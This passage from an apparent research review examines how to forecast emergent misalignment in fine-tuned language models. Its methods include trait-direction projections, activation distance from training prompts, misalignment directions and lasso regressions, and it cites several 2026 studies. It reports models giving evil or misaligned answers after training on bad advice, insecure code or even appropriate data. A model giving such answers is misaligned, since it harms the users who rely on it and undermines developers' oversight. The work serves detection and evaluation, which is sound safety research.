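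The ranking of datasets by actual harm carried over much better. In each of the six models, the order of the datasets by final misalignment was similar to their order by the average of the four smaller models, with Spearman correlations of at least 0.78. A simple alternative to transferring a score may therefore be to fine-tune a small model on each dataset and use the results to rank the datasets for the large one. The set included both nearly harmless and clearly harmful data, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The ranking also gives little information about the size of the change, which can be large in one model and almost zero in another.

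Villegas-Suarez and colleagues came closest to testing whether dataset scores from one model apply to another. They computed projections on Qwen2.5-7B and measured misalignment in the much larger Qwen3.6-27B. Within a subject, the small model's scores would have ranked the datasets fairly well by the large model's misalignment. But both models are from the same family, and a judge that rated only how wrong the datasets were would have produced a similar ranking.

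### Coverage by trait and model

According to *Where is the Mind?*, the original 2025 paper used directions for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. There is much less independent evidence for hallucination than for the other two. Zeng and colleagues could easily steer hallucination, raising it by an average of 39 points in Qwen3-8B, but they didn't forecast the effect of any dataset. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues projected false facts onto a hallucination direction, but they compared misalignment across datasets, not hallucination.

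*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) measures seven trait directions after fine-tuning, including hallucination, and cautions that its results don't validate every trait reading. Its sycophancy direction barely distinguished advice with a lot of pushback from advice with none (AUROC 0.57, where guessing gives 0.50).

Hallucination may also be harder to forecast than evil because it depends on what the model knows. Training on even a correct answer about an obscure mineral might teach a model to state things it doesn't know, if the model had never learned that fact. A direct test would fine-tune a model on several datasets, some of correct facts it doesn't know and others of plainly invented ones, then check how often it makes things up on other subjects.

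The table shows the most direct independent test for each combination. "Forecast" means researchers scored the data with the original model, fine-tuned it, and measured the same trait. "Partial" means they scored the data but departed from this design, for example by using the finished model. "Monitoring" means reading a model's activations during or after fine-tuning, and "steering" means researchers tested only steering. A dash means no listed study tested that combination.

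| Model family | Evil | Sycophancy | Hallucination | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Forecast | Forecast | Partial | Kowal and colleagues; Villegas-Suarez and colleagues |
| Llama | Forecast | Forecast | – | Kowal and colleagues |
| OLMo | Steering | Partial | – | Moskvoretskii and colleagues; Yang and colleagues |
| SmolLM and Tülu | – | Partial | – | Yang and colleagues |
| Gemma and Mistral | Monitoring | Monitoring | – | Nghiem and colleagues |
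| Phi | – | Monitoring | – | Nghiem and colleagues |
| gpt-oss | Steering | Steering | Steering | Zeng and colleagues |
| Apertus | Steering | Steering | – | Moskvoretskii and colleagues |

The four "forecast" entries come from filtering experiments, so they don't show how accurately the average score predicts the shift from a new dataset.

Other traits have been tested even less. Dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism have been partly tested in Qwen, with general misalignment as the outcome. Honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness, corrigibility, power-seeking and confidence have been tested for monitoring in Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and Phi. Hadley and Gultepe's number sequences amount to a forecast test for favourite animals in Gemma and Llama, and the projections did not predict the changes. Most of the therapy, teaching and agentic traits have only been tested by steering, in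 Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. A developer who wants to forecast these traits would therefore first have to fine-tune on a few datasets and check whether the scores predict the changes.

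## Predicting which questions will reveal the change

A projection score gives a dataset one number for each trait, but fine-tuning changes a model's answers to some questions much more than to others. A model trained on bad medical advice might recommend a dangerous way to make quick money and still translate a letter correctly. The projection difference is the same for both requests because its derivation drops the test question from the formula.

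Even a perfect forecast of the overall misalignment rate would not show which questions will reveal the change. Domingues and colleagues measured 104 fine-tuned models on the eight standard questions and on eight separate behaviours. The rate on the standard questions predicted the average change in behaviour well, with a correlation of 0.84. However, among 1,317 pairs of models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

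### Distance from the training prompts

Li and colleagues forecast where misalignment will appear by measuring how similar each test question is to the training prompts, as the untrained model represents them:

1. Run the untrained model on the training prompts, record the activation at the last token of each one, and average these to get the centre of the training prompts, $\mu$.
2. Record the activation $a(q)$ at the last token of each test question $q$.
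3. Calculate the distance between the two:

$$d(q) = 1 - \cos\left(a(q), \mu\right)$$

Suppose each activation has just two numbers and the centre of a set of medical prompts is (4, 3). A question about a sports injury at (3, 4) has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the centre, so its distance (1 minus the similarity) is 0.04. A translation request at (−3, 4) has a similarity of 0 and a distance of 1. The smaller distance predicts that training on bad medical advice will change the model's answer to the injury question more than its answer to the translation request.

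A simplified case suggests why this might work. Take a single layer that multiplies its input $h$ by a weight matrix $W$. One step of gradient descent on a training example changes $W$ by $-\eta\, g\, h_{\text{train}}^\top$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The output for a test question then changes by

$$\Delta W\, h_{\text{test}} = -\eta\, g \left(h_{\text{train}}^\top h_{\text{test}}\right)$$

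The dot product is large when the two inputs are similar, so the model changes more on questions similar to the training input. The direction of the change comes from $g$, which depends on the training response. A real model has many layers, so this is only a motivation, but it shows that distance and projection could complement each other, because distance relates to which questions the change affects and projection to what the change consists of.

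Distance can't replace a trait score, because distance depends only on the prompts. Replacing the correct solutions in a set of mathematics problems with wrong ones doesn't change the set's distance to any test question.

### The correlation of −0.73

To get test questions, Li's group sampled 2,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a collection of requests that people have made to chatbots. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer each one under an instruction to be evil and kept the 822 whose answers scored above 50 out of 100 for evil, so that every remaining question can draw an evil answer.

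They then fine-tuned models in 12 settings, which combined six models of 14 to 32 billion parameters with insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice. A language model scored how evil the answers were, though its scores agreed only moderately with human ratings. The average Spearman correlation between a question's distance from the training prompts and the evil score of its answers was −0.73 after training, compared with −0.07 before. Fine-tuning therefore produced the tendency for questions closer to the training prompts to get more evil answers.

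These correlations are between averages, however. Li and colleagues sorted the questions by distance, divided them into groups of at most 20, and correlated the groups' average scores with their distances. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual questions. If the relationship is a straight line and the remaining variation is random, then for groups of $k$ questions

$$r_{\text{groups}} \approx \frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2 + (1-r^2)/k}}$$

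where $r$ is the correlation for individual questions. With $k = 20$, an individual correlation of only −0.23 is enough to produce −0.73. Distance might then account for about 5% of the variation between questions. The true figure could be higher, because a curved relationship would also pull the grouped correlation away from −1. The grouped result is the relevant one for a developer who wants to choose 100 questions that are likely to reveal a problem. It says much less about any single question.

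The published figures also come from whichever layer gave the strongest correlation in each setting, though this probably matters less. With about 42 groups, correlations between unrelated quantities would have a standard deviation of about 0.16, and the strongest negative correlation in 20 independent attempts would be about −0.3. Neighbouring layers are similar, so choosing among them has a smaller effect than this, and the correlation was negative across many layers. But the −0.07 before training presumably comes from the layers that worked best after training, which makes the difference between the correlations before and after training look somewhat larger than it is. Choosing the layer on half of the questions and reporting the correlation on the other half would solve this.

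The type of distance can matter more than the layer. For Gemma-3-27B trained on insecure code, replacing the cosine with straight-line distance reversed the sign of the correlation. Activations in this model all point in nearly the same direction but differ in length, so straight-line distance mostly measures differences in length.

### Open-ended questions

A question's distance from a dataset may partly measure how much freedom the question gives the model. "Write me a poem" leaves more room for a harmful answer than "translate this sentence". Li and colleagues found that more open-ended questions tended to lie closer to the medical, financial and sports datasets, which make up eight of the 12 settings.

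Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, show that such freedom predicts misalignment. They had a language model rate, from the prompt alone, whether each prompt left low, medium or high room for a coherent misaligned answer. Prompts with higher ratings had higher misalignment rates after fine-tuning. The weak correlation before training doesn't rule this explanation out, because a well-behaved model doesn't use the freedom to do harm.

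The insecure-code models provide better evidence that distance is predictive, because open-endedness was not strongly related to distance from the code prompts. On all 2,000 sampled questions, the correlations for four of these models ranged from −0.64 to −0.86. For the advice datasets, a regression that includes both distance and open-endedness would show how much distance adds to the prediction.

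Li's group also used distance to argue that fine-tuning doesn't simply give the model an evil persona. When they told models that had not been fine-tuned to be evil, the correlation with distance averaged only −0.08, but it ranged from −0.66 in OLMo to +0.69 in Gemma. In OLMo, the correlation was slightly stronger with the evil instruction than with fine-tuning, so the contrast is less clear than it appears from the averages.

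### Harmless data and nearby questions

A question's distance from the training data could be an especially useful predictor when that data contains nothing harmful. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four models on appropriate answers, such as advice to scientists to keep and share their research data. When asked about app users' personal data, the models gave misaligned answers 12–31% of the time, up from at most 2.4% before training. On the eight standard questions, the rate stayed below 1%.

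An evil projection would probably miss this dataset, because good advice to scientists isn't evil. A distance measure might have selected the privacy questions for testing, because the untrained models represented them much like the training prompts. But the researchers deliberately wrote the test questions to resemble those prompts, and the connection would be harder to find in a company's data. The connection doesn't depend entirely on shared words, since rewording the questions reduced the misalignment but left it well above the original level.

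### The same content in another format

Changing only the format of the training data can substantially change its effect. Li and colleagues rewrote a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences as code. In one of the original examples, the user asks what music the model likes, and it says it likes out-of-tune recorder solos. In the code version, the user asks for a function that returns the model's favourite music, and the function returns the same sentence. The researchers also rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as conversational advice.

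The code versions caused less misalignment in every comparison, by 52.5% on average. This fits the distance account, because the conversational test questions resemble advice prompts more than coding prompts. But rewriting also changes what the model learns to write, and a harmful claim inside a program may teach it something different from the same claim in a conversation. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

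Askin and colleagues used 12 datasets that combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Misalignment generally spread more to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject. A developer who has trained a model on bad medical advice should therefore worry more about its financial advice than about its medical summaries.

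### Several misalignment directions

Format also affects the direction in which fine-tuning moves a model. For each fine-tuned model, Li and colleagues calculated a misalignment direction from the difference between its activations on misaligned and aligned answers. The table gives the cosine similarities between these directions, averaged over layers.

| Model | Training datasets compared | Cosine |
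|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Medical advice and financial advice | +0.77 |
| OLMo | Financial advice and insecure code | +0.18 |
| OLMo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | +0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | +0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

The directions for bad medical advice and odd taste in music are more similar to each other than the directions for the same medical advice in two formats, even though the two subjects have little in common.

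Removing the wrong direction can also make a model more misaligned. After training on medical advice, 4.5% of OLMo's answers were misaligned. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction increased it to 15.3%.

These results are a problem for forecasts that use a single evil direction, because no direction can be close to both of two perpendicular ones. If a direction's cosines with the two are $a$ and $b$, then $a^2 + b^2$ is at most 1, so $a$ and $b$ can't both exceed about 0.71. A direction that perfectly matches the effect of training on medical advice would give a score near zero to a dataset that moves the model only along the insecure-code direction.

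The table doesn't directly test persona vectors, though, because it compares directions from fine-tuned models, while persona vectors come from the model before fine-tuning. Finding out which datasets the persona vector suits would require comparing it with each of these directions.

Nadaf also found evidence that different domains share a common structure. He extracted a subspace spanned by four directions for each of four domains in an untrained model. A shared core captured 89% of the subspace for code and 94% of the subspace for sports. This is compatible with the low cosines above, because perpendicular directions can lie in the same subspace. A score based on several directions might therefore detect datasets that a single evil direction misses.

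The evidence for one common direction comes mainly from advice datasets. Nadaf found a similarity of 0.90 between models trained on medical, financial and sports advice. Haseeb and Tahir (*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, 2026) studied the same three subjects in Qwen2.5-3B. They ranked its attention heads, components that move information between tokens, by how much each contributed to misalignment. Three of the top five were the same in all three fine-tuned models. Restoring the top five to their original behaviour reduced misaligned answers from 51% to 13% in the model trained on financial advice, but only from 39% to 23% in the one trained on medical advice. They didn't test a model trained on code.

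### Where distance fails

The distance measure works on questions with different meanings, but not on different wordings of one question. Li and colleagues made 200 versions of the eight standard questions by appending random tokens and 100 more by paraphrasing. Appending tokens hardly changes a question's meaning, but the evil scores for a single question varied by 52 to 74 points on average, depending on the model.

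They compared three predictors of this variation: distance, the fine-tuned model's misalignment direction, and a new direction, which they fitted by regressing the fine-tuned model's evil scores for the 822 questions on the untrained model's activations. The correlation would be strongly negative if distance were a good predictor, and strongly positive if either direction were.

| Model and training data | Change to the question | Distance | Misalignment direction | Fitted direction |
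|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical | Random tokens | −0.06 | +0.34 | +0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical | Paraphrase | −0.23 | +0.24 | +0.42 |
| Gemma-3-27B, code | Random tokens | −0.10 | −0.06 | +0.55 |
| Gemma-3-27B, code | Paraphrase | −0.03 | +0.21 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, code | Random tokens | −0.12 | +0.69 | +0.75 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, code | Paraphrase | +0.07 | +0.15 | +0.33 |

Distance is nearly useless for choosing between wordings of a question, so a developer who uses it to choose test questions should still try several wordings of each. The fitted direction does better, but fitting it requires hundreds of scored answers from the fine-tuned model, so it can predict how that model will respond to new wordings only after the training run.

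### Scores for individual questions

Zhang and colleagues predicted scores for individual questions without averaging them in groups. They took the untrained model's activation $a_i$ for each question, chose 150 random directions $d_j$, and calculated the squared projections:

$$x_{ij} = \left(a_i^\top d_j\right)^2$$

A lasso regression, which sets the weights of unhelpful inputs to zero, then used these 150 numbers to predict how harmless the fine-tuned model's answers would be.

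They tested the regression by cross-validation, fitting it on some of the questions and predicting the rest in turn. The predictions accounted for 22–52% of the variation between questions. They also shuffled the scores among the questions 200 times and repeated the analysis each time. The real data gave a better result than every shuffle, so the relationship is very unlikely to be due to chance. The predictions were still imprecise, with a typical error of 16 to 21 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 24 to 27 for always predicting the average.

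The withheld questions were put to the same fine-tuned models as the rest, so this test doesn't show whether the regression can make predictions for a new dataset. Its inputs also contain no information about the training data, so it may mostly have learned which questions easily lead to harmful answers, whatever the model trains on. Two of the three settings used the same model and the same 320 questions, but one trained the model on financial advice and the other on insecure code. Fitting the regression on one setting and testing it on the other would show how much of the prediction is specific to the dataset.

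Nadaf made a forecast that does use the training data but doesn't need a fine-tuned model. It estimates how the first training step would change the model's preference between a misaligned and an aligned answer to each question. The estimates correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual changes in preference during training. But most of this correlation, too, reflected how easily each question's answers shift in general. The preference for misaligned answers also rose after training on the educational version of the insecure code.

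A regression like Zhang's is still useful after fine-tuning. A developer could have a judge score the answers to a few hundred questions, predict the scores for thousands more, and then test the questions with the worst predicted scores.
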